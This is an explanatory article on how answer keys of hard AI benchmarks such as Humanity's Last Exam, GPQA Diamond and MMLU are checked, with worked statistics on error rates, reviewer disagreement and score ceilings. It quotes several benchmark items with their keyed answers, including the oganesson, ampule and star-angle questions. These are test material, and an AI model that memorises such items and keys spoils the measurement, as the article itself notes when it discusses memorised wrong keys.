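# Checking answer keys for questions that few experts can answer

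## What an answer key is and why hard ones are difficult to check

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most benchmarks of academic knowledge use closed questions, which each have one definite answer. The answer key is the set of answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct when grading. As AI systems mastered school and university material, benchmark makers turned to specialists for harder questions. For some of these questions, very few people can tell whether the answer in the key is right.

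The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse publicly challenged the chemistry and biology answers and estimated that 29% conflicted with published research.

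### How a closed question is graded

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has two question formats. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest are exact-match questions, for which the system has to produce a short answer of its own.

In one exact-match sample question, the answer is the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone in the attachment of a hummingbird's tail muscle. A second AI model marks the response. It receives the question, the response and the keyed answer, picks out the final answer from the response and decides whether it matches the key. Its instructions allow a small margin on numerical answers, but forbid it to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the keyed one. An anatomist who counted the tendons correctly would therefore still be marked wrong if the key held the wrong number.

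One multiple-choice sample question comes from computer science. It describes a process on a graph (points, with lines between some pairs of them) that starts with one line, whose ends are numbered 0 and 1. At each step, one end, picked at random, moves to a random neighbour of the other end. The task is to say for which of five classes of graph this process always settles into a state where every choice of line and numbering is equally likely. A reader with some mathematics can check the answer by reasoning alone, which isn't possible for the number of tendons. Every move is as likely as its reverse, so once all the choices are equally likely, they stay that way. The process reaches that state only if it can get from any choice to any other. It can't do so if the graph is in separate pieces, or if it is bipartite, meaning that its points form two groups with lines only between the groups,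 because end 0 then always stays in the same group. Only option D, the connected non-bipartite graphs, excludes both cases.

The writer submits a question, its answer and a rationale, which is a written explanation of why the keyed answer is correct. The rationale is for reviewers, the people other than the writer who check the question, its answer or both. It is not used in grading.

### Four faults

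The most obvious fault in an answer key is a wrong answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks, checking the questions independently of the review that had admitted them. One question from Humanity's Last Exam gives some of the angles between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gave −√2. The question writer's algebra was correct and leads to 2 − √2, about 0.59, but the final arithmetic was wrong. The error can be caught without knowing relativity, because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and neither can the ratio.

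Other questions are ambiguous. One undergraduate problem in the same audit is whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its rest position "more quickly" with weaker friction than with the critical amount. The key was "No". Critical friction gives the fastest return without overshoot, but a particle with less friction can reach the rest position sooner and then swing past it. The right answer depends on whether "return" means reaching the rest position or settling there.

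A clearly worded question can still have no single answer if it leaves out an assumption. One research-level question asked for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins, to three decimals, without giving the energy formula. Physicists commonly use two conventions for the spin terms, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by adding the formula.

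Finally, an answer can be right even when its rationale is wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. They judged the question, answer and rationale separately and sorted defects into 19 kinds, ten of which affect only the rationale. They note that these ten don't change scores, because grading uses only the question and the answer. But these defects make checking harder, because a reviewer who spots a false step in the rationale may reject a correct answer.

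A key error is a keyed answer that is wrong or is not the only right answer to the question as written. Ambiguities, missing assumptions and bad arithmetic can all cause key errors. A bad rationale does not count as a key error if the keyed answer is still the only right one.

The kinds overlap. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The key was "less than 1", with the rationale that the two jobs run different routines on the chip and round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the algorithm's formula gives. That seems the better reading of a question about an algorithm, but an engineer who had observed the rate on real hardware could reasonably defend the original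 key. The case could equally be classed as one of missing assumptions.

Sometimes the grading program rejects a correct answer even though the key is also correct. In the physics audit, one model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and received zero because the key had √6P/18, although the two expressions are equal. Reviewers examined 250 rejected responses across four of the benchmarks, and Ansari and colleagues attributed 95 of the rejections to the grader. An audit that counts these as key errors will overstate how many errors the key contains.

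### A wrong key or a wrong reviewer

When a reviewer rejects a key, either the key or the reviewer may be wrong, so checkers never observe key errors directly. Most audits produce an expert disagreement rate, which is the share of checked questions on which reviewers end up rejecting the keyed answer, under a stated rule for counting.

The rate at which reviewers disagree with answer keys can differ greatly from the share of keys that are wrong. Let e be the share of keys that are wrong, s the share of wrong keys that reviewers catch, and f the share of right keys that they reject by mistake. The disagreement rate is then es + (1 − e)f. If 10 keys in 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 8 of them but also reject 9 of the 90 right ones, they reject 17 keys, nearly double the number that are wrong. If they catch only 3 of the 10 and reject no right keys, the disagreement rate is 3%, well below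 the true error rate of 10%.

Competent reviewers can still misjudge a question. In the physics audit, two doctoral students reviewed each of 196 questions and disagreed on 56 (28.6%). In 34 of those, they differed over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In 19, one blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the AI system, which is the confusion at issue here. A third reviewer settled all 56. Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every reviewer had read an AI system's preliminary review, and the same mistake in it could have misled both.

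The rate also depends on the counting rule. The same verdicts give a higher rate if one dissenter is enough for a question to count as disputed than if a second reviewer has to agree. Some audits add an author rebuttal, which lets the question writer answer a reviewer's objection before the question counts as disputed. This lowers f, the mistaken rejections, but it may also lower s if writers talk reviewers out of sound objections.

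### What key errors do to scores

If a fraction e of the answer keys is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores about 1 − e, the score ceiling. If one key in ten is wrong, the ceiling is about 90%.

A model can score higher than a perfect answerer if it makes some of the same mistakes as the question writer. If 10 of 100 questions have wrong keys, a perfect answerer scores 90, because its correct answers to those 10 are marked wrong. A model that answers 86 of the other 90 questions correctly and repeats the writer's mistake on 6 of the 10 scores 92.

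Land and Bikel (2026) report a similar case in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked at the items whose labels appeared to be wrong. One reward model (a model that scores other systems' replies, usually to predict which ones people would prefer) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Either the benchmark data had leaked into its training or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark; the responses alone cannot show which. This evidence is limited because the effect appeared on benchmarks where the key records which of several replies is better, which depends more on judgment than a count of tendons does, and because an AI model made the final decision about which labels were wrong.

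For physics, there is a rough measure of the ceiling. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with up to five attempts at each. They sent reviewers the 98 questions on which the model never matched the key. The reviewers blamed the question or the key in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. If they are right, a perfect answerer could expect to score about 57% on the original key (116 of 202), which makes the model's 47% look much stronger. The ceiling may be even lower, because nobody examined the 104 questions on which the model did match the key, and some of those keys could also be wrong.

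A small share of errors matters most when strong models have similar scores near the top. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) give the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems of which about 5% are invalid. After the set was revised, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared.

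### How far a sample can be trusted

Few groups can afford to check every question, so they check a sample, and the luck of the draw pushes the result up or down. If reviewers find a rate p in n randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose they check 200 questions and reject 20 keys. Then p is 0.10 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/200), or about 4.2 percentage points, so the rate for the whole set plausibly lies between 6% and 14%. They would have to check 800 questions to halve the margin.

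The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, which moved the figure by seven points in the worked example above. It also assumes a random sample. The 98 physics questions were chosen because a model had failed on them, so 86 in 98 is not an estimate of the error rate in physics questions generally.

### MMLU, where ordinary specialists could settle the matter

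Faulty keys are older than these very hard questions. MMLU, for years the standard test of broad knowledge in language models, consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects that students gathered from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-annotate 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key matched it. They consulted a question's original source when they could find it. More than 9% of the sample had some fault, and an estimated 6.49% of the whole benchmark does.

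Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions. About 30 of those had wrong keys, and most of the others were unclear. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The scores on the whole subject are above the 43% ceiling given by 1 − e. That formula is only approximate, because a model can still get the mark on an unclear question, or on one with two right options, by happening to choose the keyed option. Some models may also have memorised wrong keys. Gema and colleagues suspected this in law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

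Many of the faults were clerical. In college chemistry, software had cut long questions in two, so that the end of the question became option A and option D disappeared. The key for one logic question listed (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, though the two formulas are equivalent. A competent person with the textbook can settle cases like these, so annotators agreed well on whether a question had a fault. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. A few questions were harder to settle, such as one on corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, for which two reputable data sources gave conflicting answers.

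Easy errors do not always get fixed. Land and Bikel found that wrong keys had been copied from older benchmarks into newer ones. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Repairs can also add errors. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a language model wrote extra options that were meant to be wrong, and some of them turned out to be right.

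### When only a few people know the answer

A checker has to know the subject to mark an MMLU question, but some questions in Humanity's Last Exam require knowing one particular result. The organisers accepted questions from unpublished research and deliberately included knowledge from contributors' own experiments that outsiders would struggle to find in the literature. Phan and colleagues report that in several cases one reviewer confirmed an answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the other reviewers had missed. The same key would have looked wrong to a panel without that reviewer.

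The rule for admitting questions adds to the difficulty by raising the share of wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam applied a model filter, which accepts a question only if current AI models fail to give the keyed answer. For multiple-choice questions, it allowed one model to match the key, in case that model had guessed. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly counts as having failed. Suppose there are 1,000 submissions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If models match the key on 800 of the 950 sound questions and on none of the 50 wrong ones, 150 sound questions and 50 wrong ones remain. The error share has risen from 5% to 25% before human review begins. Real filters will have a smaller effect, but in the same direction.

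A checker in this position still has several kinds of evidence. The most direct comes from solving the problem independently, ideally before reading the rationale, because a fluent explanation is hard to ignore once read. The auditors of the research-level physics set had to work this way because its makers keep the official solutions private. This method suits the graph question, but a checker couldn't use it to answer the hummingbird question without dissecting a bird.

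The obvious way to check the hummingbird answer is to search the literature. But papers can contradict one another, and if the answer comes from an unpublished experiment, the lack of a supporting paper proves little. Computation is more decisive, but it only works for questions that someone can state exactly enough to program. For the graph question, a short program could run the process on small examples from each class and reveal a wrong option within minutes.

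An author rebuttal can reveal information that only the question's writer has. But the writer also has a stake in the outcome. Humanity's Last Exam offered prize money of up to $5,000 per question and co-authorship of the paper for accepted questions. Comparing many answers to the same question requires no expert at first. If the strongest models keep giving the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking, and statistical methods can rank questions by how suspicious that pattern is.

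Sometimes checkers still can't confirm or refute the keyed answer to a question. Zhai and colleagues classify such questions separately as uncertain items. The error rate an audit reports for an answer key depends on whether it counts these items as errors, counts them as correct, or leaves them out.

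## GPQA and its two expert validators

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA, short for "Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. Its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry are meant to be ones that a specialist can answer but an intelligent outsider can't, even with a search engine. The team planned to use the questions in experiments on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such experiments need an answer key that someone can vouch for, so the team paid two more specialists to attempt every question before seeing the keyed answer.

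### From draft to finished question

A specialist writes the question and its four options, marks one option as correct and adds a rationale. A first expert from the same field answers the question without the key, then sees the key and the rationale and comments on the question. The writer revises it. A second expert answers the revised version, also before seeing the key. Finally, three skilled non-experts, who are specialists in other sciences, try it without the key but with free use of the web.

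GPQA's makers allowed only one revision of each question, after the first expert's review, so the second expert's comments came too late to change it. In a post on New York University's website, one of the makers describes a physics question affected by this. It concerns Kraus operators, matrices that describe how noise changes a quantum state. The first expert chose the wrong option, then admitted a careless mistake and remarked that a solver could have found the answer by elimination. The second expert objected to the wording because noise processes have Kraus operators and states don't, but the wording stayed.

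One of the coefficients in the question was also wrong, but a physicist who wrote to the makers could still work out which option was keyed, since only that option met the general conditions that any answer must satisfy. A strict auditor might count this as a key error because the answer doesn't follow from the question as written, while a lenient one would let it pass because competent readers can still identify the keyed option.

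The whole set cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the post's author, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The post roughly estimates that one question took 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of the two experts and 20 for each of the three non-experts, for a total of two hours, or about $200. By this estimate, the makers paid for an hour of work to show that a question was hard for non-experts and half an hour to check that its answer was right. The non-experts actually spent longer, over 35 minutes per question on average.

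### What the bonuses rewarded

GPQA tied its bonuses to the validators' answers, whereas Humanity's Last Exam later paid for accepted questions. A question writer earned more when the experts chose the keyed answer and when the non-experts missed it. Validators earned more for choosing the keyed answer, and the NYU post describes the non-experts' bonuses as large.

The expert bonus encouraged writers to ask clear questions with defensible answers, and the non-expert bonus encouraged them to make the questions difficult. Either bonus alone would be easy to exploit, because writers could satisfy experts with trivial questions or stump non-experts with unanswerable ones. The validators' bonus discouraged careless answers. It mattered most for non-experts, because a question can look Google-proof if nobody searches hard for the answer.

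A question writer could still earn a fair amount from a question with a wrong key. The bonus for non-expert failure is at least as easy to earn, because a non-expert who finds the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose, with weights invented for illustration, that the writer gets one unit for each of the two experts who matches the key and one for each of the three non-experts who misses it. On a sound question that 80% of experts and 34% of non-experts get right, the writer can expect 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.66, or about 3.6 units. If the key is wrong and everyone matches it only a quarter of the time, the writer can still expect 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.75, or about 2.8 units. If the key repeats a misconception that 60% of experts share, and non-experts still match it a quarter of the time, the writer can expect about 3.5 units, almost as much as for the sound question.

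Paying only when both experts matched the key would penalize random errors much more heavily. The chance of a payout would fall from 64% on the sound question to about 6% on the one with the wrong key. Shared misconceptions would be penalized less, with the chance of a payout still at 36%.

The validators' bonus has a related weakness, since it rewards matching the key even when the key is wrong. An expert who suspects that the question writer made a common textbook mistake can earn more by choosing the mistaken answer, and the four options make it easier to guess which answer the writer intended.

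Most wrong keys are presumably honest errors, though, and the first expert's feedback helps with those. The writer learns that a colleague disagrees while there is still time to correct the key, before the second expert gives the verdict that the money depends on.

### How often the experts matched the key

Across all submitted questions, before any selection, expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time and non-experts chose it 34% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%.

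The makers then read all the expert responses. In a quarter of the cases where an expert had chosen a different answer from the key, the expert had explained how they went wrong. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). The NYU post therefore estimates that about 74% of submitted questions have an objective answer and concludes that up to 26% may contain mistakes.

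According to GPQA's creator, the 74% discounts mistakes that the experts found in their own work, which makes the questions look better. The summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gets this backwards, describing the 74% as the result of discounting questions that the experts found flawed.

The 74% estimate could be too low or too high. Some experts will have made mistakes that they never noticed or admitted, and each of those counts against a sound question, which lowers the estimate. But the experts who did admit mistakes had first read the rationale, in which the question's author had already argued for the answer. An expert persuaded by a fluent explanation may have been right the first time, in which case the admission raises the estimate wrongly.

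An expert who guesses at random on a four-option question will match the key a quarter of the time, whether the key is right or wrong. If wrong keys caused all of the remaining 26% of disagreement, and experts matched wrong keys a quarter of the time by chance, then the share of wrong keys would be 0.26/0.75, or about 35%. The 26% is therefore not a strict upper limit on that share, although the post treats it as one. It is probably still an overestimate, because specialists in the same field often know different things, and some of the misses that experts didn't admit must come from ignorance.

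### How the Diamond subset was chosen

Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To qualify, a question had to be answered incorrectly by most of the non-experts who tried it and correctly, according to the key, by both experts. One expert's wrong answer could be excused if it resulted from a clear, demonstrable mistake.

The exception covers more than a third of Diamond's questions if labindex, an online catalogue of AI benchmarks, is correct in giving the experts' accuracy as 81.3%. Two experts answered each of the 198 questions, so about 322 of their 396 answers were right and 74 were wrong. The selection rule allows at most one wrong answer per question, so the 74 wrong answers belong to 74 different questions. That leaves only 124 questions on which both experts matched the key blind. On the other 74, one expert matched it blind, and the makers attributed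 the other expert's miss to a mistake by that expert. Land and Bikel describe Diamond as requiring both experts to answer correctly, which overstates the evidence for its key.

The same arithmetic makes expert accuracy on Diamond a poor standard for judging AI systems. The rule guarantees that at least one of the two validators answered each question correctly, so the figure could never have fallen below 50%. Some leaderboards make a different mistake. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, for instance, lists the experts' 65% accuracy alongside the 198 Diamond questions, although that figure comes from the full, unselected set.

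Selecting on agreement removes wrong keys, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how many. The model uses the estimate that 26% of submitted questions are faulty and treats the two experts' answers as independent. Given an assumed rate at which experts match faulty keys, their overall accuracy of 65% determines how often they match sound ones.

| Chance that an expert matches a faulty key | Chance that an expert matches a sound key | Faulty share after both experts match |
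|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 79% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 70% | 15.1% |

If experts match faulty keys only by luck, requiring two blind matches cuts the faulty share from 26% to about 3%. If experts tend to share the writer's misconceptions, many more faulty keys remain. The NYU post makes the same point without this calculation. Its author puts the share of objective questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and guesses that experts seldom reach the keyed answer for the wrong reason, but says this is intuition and nobody has measured it. The post suggests that writers and validators could discuss each question to find out whether they had understood it the same way.

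The condition on non-experts, by contrast, slightly favors faulty keys. If outsiders match a sound key 34% of the time and a faulty one 25% of the time, at least two of the three will miss the sound key in 73% of cases and the faulty one in 84%. A model filter has the same effect, but more strongly.

Requiring agreement also favours sound questions that more specialists can answer. Suppose that 90% of specialists in a field can answer one question and 30% can answer another. Two randomly chosen specialists will both get the first right 81% of the time and the second only 9% of the time. If writers submit equal numbers of each kind, the first will outnumber the second nine to one in the final set. The exception for demonstrable mistakes reduces this effect a little, because an expert may miss an answer and still recognise it afterwards. But a question that depends on one obscure result, of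 the sort that Humanity's Last Exam accepted, is unlikely to get in. Diamond's key is more reliable partly because the subset leaves out many of the questions whose answers are hardest to check.

### Later checks of Diamond

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) produced the most thorough published re-check as a by-product of *FindTheFlaws*. They wanted worked solutions to hard problems, some correct and some with planted errors, to test whether a reader or a model could spot the mistakes. They had GPT-4 rewrite the writer's rationale for each of the 198 Diamond questions as numbered steps, then hired 20 experts, 17 of them with a doctorate in a relevant field, to check the results.

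The experts disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions (3.5%), and the project set those aside as unreliable. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already doubted the answer. A real fault is more likely in those cases, because two specialists hired years apart for different jobs had the same doubts. On three other questions, the new expert was confident only that the rewriting had added no errors, and withheld judgment on whether the solution was right. Counting these uncertain questions as faulty would raise the share to 5.1%.

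The check covered every question, so it has no sampling error. Its weakness is that the experts started from a solution that supported the keyed answer.

In the same project, Recchia and colleagues also asked two clinicians to answer each of 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions, without seeing the key. On 97 of them (30%), neither clinician chose the keyed answer. Most of the gap between 30% and 3.5% probably has causes other than hiding the key. The researchers had deliberately picked a set of questions on which GPT-4 was wrong 80% of the time, the clinicians were reading GPT-4's mostly wrong answers as they worked, and many practised in Britain while the key assumed American standards.

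Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model's answers matched the key only 20% of the time. One clinician answered every question, and that clinician's agreement rose from 45.6% before this hint about the key to 57.6% after it. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed (53.7% before and 54.1% after). The questions before and after the hint were different, so the hint may not explain all of the rise.

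A statistical screen gave a similar count to the expert check. Land and Bikel screened 19,164 items for suspicious answer patterns, including 165 Diamond questions. The screen flagged six of the Diamond questions, or 3.6%. At the average rate for all the benchmarks, it would have flagged seven or eight. On the flagged questions, weak models answered almost at random and strong ones settled on the same option, which was not the keyed answer. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a very convincing wrong option, which GPQA's writers were trying to create.

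On one flagged question, the models favoured the option to analyse all the chemical forms of a molecule but start with those most likely to be biologically active. Specialists could well disagree about this kind of procedural advice. Land and Bikel couldn't settle such cases without experts, so they counted all the Diamond keys as correct and left the six flagged questions for others to follow up.

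Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the questions that models were still missing. According to labindex, a secondhand source, Epoch estimated that about 8% of Diamond questions, or around 16 of 198, may be invalid. It considered at least 90% of the benchmark valid and put the highest achievable score at about 95%. If 8% of the keys are faulty, a model that answers only the other questions correctly would score 92%. Matching a quarter of the faulty keys by luck would raise that to 94%, close to Epoch's figure.

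Like the physics audit, this check started with questions where the models' answers differed from the key. It would therefore miss a wrong key that matched the models' answers, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because "may be invalid" is a weaker judgment than a rejection by a specialist who has worked through the problem.

### Scores at the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. By 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, had measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, another independent tester, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, which equals 189 out of 198 questions.

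These scores are at or above every estimate of the ceiling except the most generous. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven questions. The experts in *FindTheFlaws* rejected seven questions, which would put the ceiling at 96.5%. The questions the model missed may not be the ones the experts rejected, and if they differ, the model is matching some keys that specialists reject. Epoch's estimate of 95% would put the model slightly above the ceiling.

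Given these scores, the share of faulty questions in Diamond is probably much closer to the 3.5% to 8% of the later checks than to 26%, the low end of the NYU range. If 26% were faulty, there would be about 51 faulty questions, and a model that misses seven questions overall would have to match the key on at least 44 of them. Guessing would match about 13. Shared mistakes and memorised answers could add some matches, but hardly enough to reach 44.

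The NYU post anticipated part of this, arguing that a benchmark with a known share of errors is still useful up to the ceiling those errors set. Beyond that ceiling, it argued, rising scores increasingly reflect a model's ability to predict the question writers' mistakes. The post called this an interesting skill in its own right, but people generally don't cite GPQA scores as evidence of it.

Small differences between the leaders' scores mean little. With 198 questions and a score near 96%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points either way. The choice of tester can also affect a score as much as the choice of model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.1%, more than a point below Vals AI's score for the same model. The top two companies in Artificial Analysis's results were only one point apart.

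Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum to tell them apart. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index, its combined ranking of models, and replaced it with longer and more realistic tasks.

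GPQA lasted well by the standards of AI benchmarks. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, the group's head of benchmarking, dates its real saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after release. Some mathematics tests that people had expected to be hard were saturated as soon as the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Burnham points to the cost and effort of having several experts attempt each GPQA question. If the answer key had contained many more errors, scores would have levelled off earlier, and it would have been unclear whether the models or the questions had reached their limit.

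The update that removed GPQA Diamond from the index also corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of another test, which asks questions about long documents. Similar corrections would have done little for Diamond, because the leading models would still have only a few points left to gain even if new experts replaced all seven questions that *FindTheFlaws* set aside.

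## The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

GPQA had experts answer every question blind, but the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam let reviewers skip the full check of a rationale if it would take more than five minutes. On 23 July 2025, FutureHouse published a test of the resulting answer key in a post by Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong*. By late September the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had replied with their own check, which gave a figure of about 18%. Much of the gap seems to come from how each side counted disagreements.

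### How FutureHouse arrived at 29%

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried them on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found some of the answers in the key puzzling, so it audited the key for the 321 questions in those subjects that have no image. An agent searched for papers that supported or contradicted each answer, and a team of biologists and chemists judged answers together with their rationales. FutureHouse reported that 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, directly conflicted with evidence in the peer-reviewed literature.

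Unlike GPQA's validators, FutureHouse's experts started with the answer key and the argument for it, then checked whether published work supported them. This method suits factual questions such as the one about the hummingbird's tendons.

However, an answer can conflict with published evidence without being wrong. Where papers disagree, a search for contradictions will find one even if the key follows the better-supported side. The mistake may also be in the published paper rather than the key. The method also misses any wrong key on a point that no paper discusses. The post's finding is "conflicting evidence", but its title makes the stronger claim "likely wrong". The Decoder dropped "likely" from its headline, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, although it allowed that some of the answers might only be misleading.

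FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had built the benchmark. It argued that the demand for questions that models get wrong had produced trick questions, which confused the people who wrote and reviewed them. The audit doesn't test this explanation, which would require checking whether questions that the model filter rejected had better answer keys.

### The margin of error

FutureHouse labels the 3.7 points a 95% interval, and the label is hard to square with the size of the question set. For a rate of 29%, the formula for random samples gives a 95% margin of 3.7 points only if the sample has about 580 questions:

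1.96² × 0.29 × 0.71 / 0.037² ≈ 578.

Humanity's Last Exam has only about 450 chemistry and biology questions, including the ones with images.

The figure matches one standard error for a sample of 150, since √(0.29 × 0.71/150) is 0.037. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 7.3 points. If the experts read about 150 questions, the rate plausibly lies between 22% and 36%.

The label could still be correct if the margin was adjusted for the size of the question set. When a sample covers a large part of a fixed set, the margin for that set shrinks because fewer questions remain unread. With this correction, 3.7 points would be a proper 95% margin if the experts had read about 207 of the 321 questions. If they had read 150, the corrected margin would be 5.3 points, or a range from 24% to 34%. A mislabelled standard error seems more likely, since it needs no correction and gives a round sample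 size.

### Two disputed answers

One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, element 118. FutureHouse objects that laboratories have made only five atoms of it and that nobody has measured its properties. Theorists predict that it would be a solid, and some argue that it would be too reactive to count as noble. Papers that list the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. FutureHouse also calls the question trivia, which is a fair criticism of the benchmark but doesn't affect whether the key is right.

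The best defence is that chemists use "noble gases" as the name for a column of the periodic table, and oganesson is at the bottom of that column whatever its physical state. The date is a clue, because the first experiment to produce the element was in 2002, and a single atom of it would be rarer than anything else on the planet.

But that atom decayed in about a thousandth of a second, so the Earth had no oganesson for almost all of 2002. It's unclear from the question whether an element with no atoms present can be the rarest "on Earth". If it can't, the answer is radon, the rarest noble gas that occurs in nature. Both readings are defensible, so this counts as a key error under the definition used here. It is a weaker example of conflict with the literature, since tables of natural abundance omit oganesson because it doesn't occur naturally and don't address whether it should count in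 this question.

FutureHouse has a better case on the second question, which asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule "from the time of puncture" in a sterile environment. The beyond-use date is the time limit for using a sterile product once someone has opened it. The keyed answer is one hour, and the rationale cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for sterile preparations. The question's writer foresaw an objection and wrote in the rationale that immediate use is the best practice but the standard sets the limit at an hour.

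FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to single-dose vials, and that staff must use an opened ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. In the writer's defence, an ampule is a single-dose container, so applying the rule to all such containers would give one hour. But the question's wording weakens this defence, because people puncture a vial with a needle, whereas they snap a glass ampule open at the neck. The writer may well have had the rule for vials in mind.

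FutureHouse found a possible source of the mistake in the papers of a 2019 meeting of California's pharmacy board, where a slide could lead a reader to think that the hour applies to ampules. It noticed that AI research tools often find this slide and give the answer in the key. If FutureHouse is right about the standard, these tools are marked correct for repeating the error, while a system that reads the chapter correctly is marked wrong.

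### The Gold subset

FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a subset of 149 of the 321 questions (46%) that its software and its human experts had validated. If another 29%, or about 93 questions, conflict with the literature, then FutureHouse neither validated nor found contradicted the remaining 79 or so, roughly a quarter. Zhai and colleagues left a similar share of the whole benchmark unresolved (689 of 2,500 questions). Treating every question outside Gold as wrong would therefore badly overstate the problem.

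Other researchers soon began to use Gold as a separate benchmark. *Eigen-Agent* (2025), which introduces a system of cooperating AI agents for scientific questions, tested several 2025 models on it. Grok-4 scored 30.2%, GPT-5 22.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.8%. The organisers measured GPT-5 at 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6% on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam with the original key.

A model that scores 25% on a set where 29% of the keys are wrong, and never matches a wrong key, gets about 36% on the sound questions. GPT-5's score on Gold is well below that, even allowing for its margin of error of nearly 7 points. The comparison is loose, because about two-fifths of the full exam is mathematics and Gold has none. Even so, the models missed at least 70% of the questions that FutureHouse had vetted, so wrong keys can't have been the main reason for their low scores in 2025. Wrong keys lower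 the score much more for a model that can answer most of the sound questions.

A question enters Gold if a literature search and a reader of the literature can confirm its answer, which favours systems that search well. The *Eigen-Agent* system combines literature search with several agents that correct one another. Using the model DeepSeek V3.1, it scored 48.3% on Gold, while the model alone scored 13.4%. On hard biology questions from another benchmark, SuperGPQA, the system improved on the model by only about 3 points. The model had much more room to improve on Gold, though, so the selection of questions explains at most part of the difference between the two gains.

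*Eigen-Agent* also says that experts "corrected" the questions in Gold, while FutureHouse calls Gold a subset of validated questions. If FutureHouse changed any answers, scores on Gold and scores on the same questions under the original key measure slightly different things.

### The organisers' figures

The organisers first replied in a revision of the preprint by Phan and colleagues. A slightly reworded reply appeared in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026.

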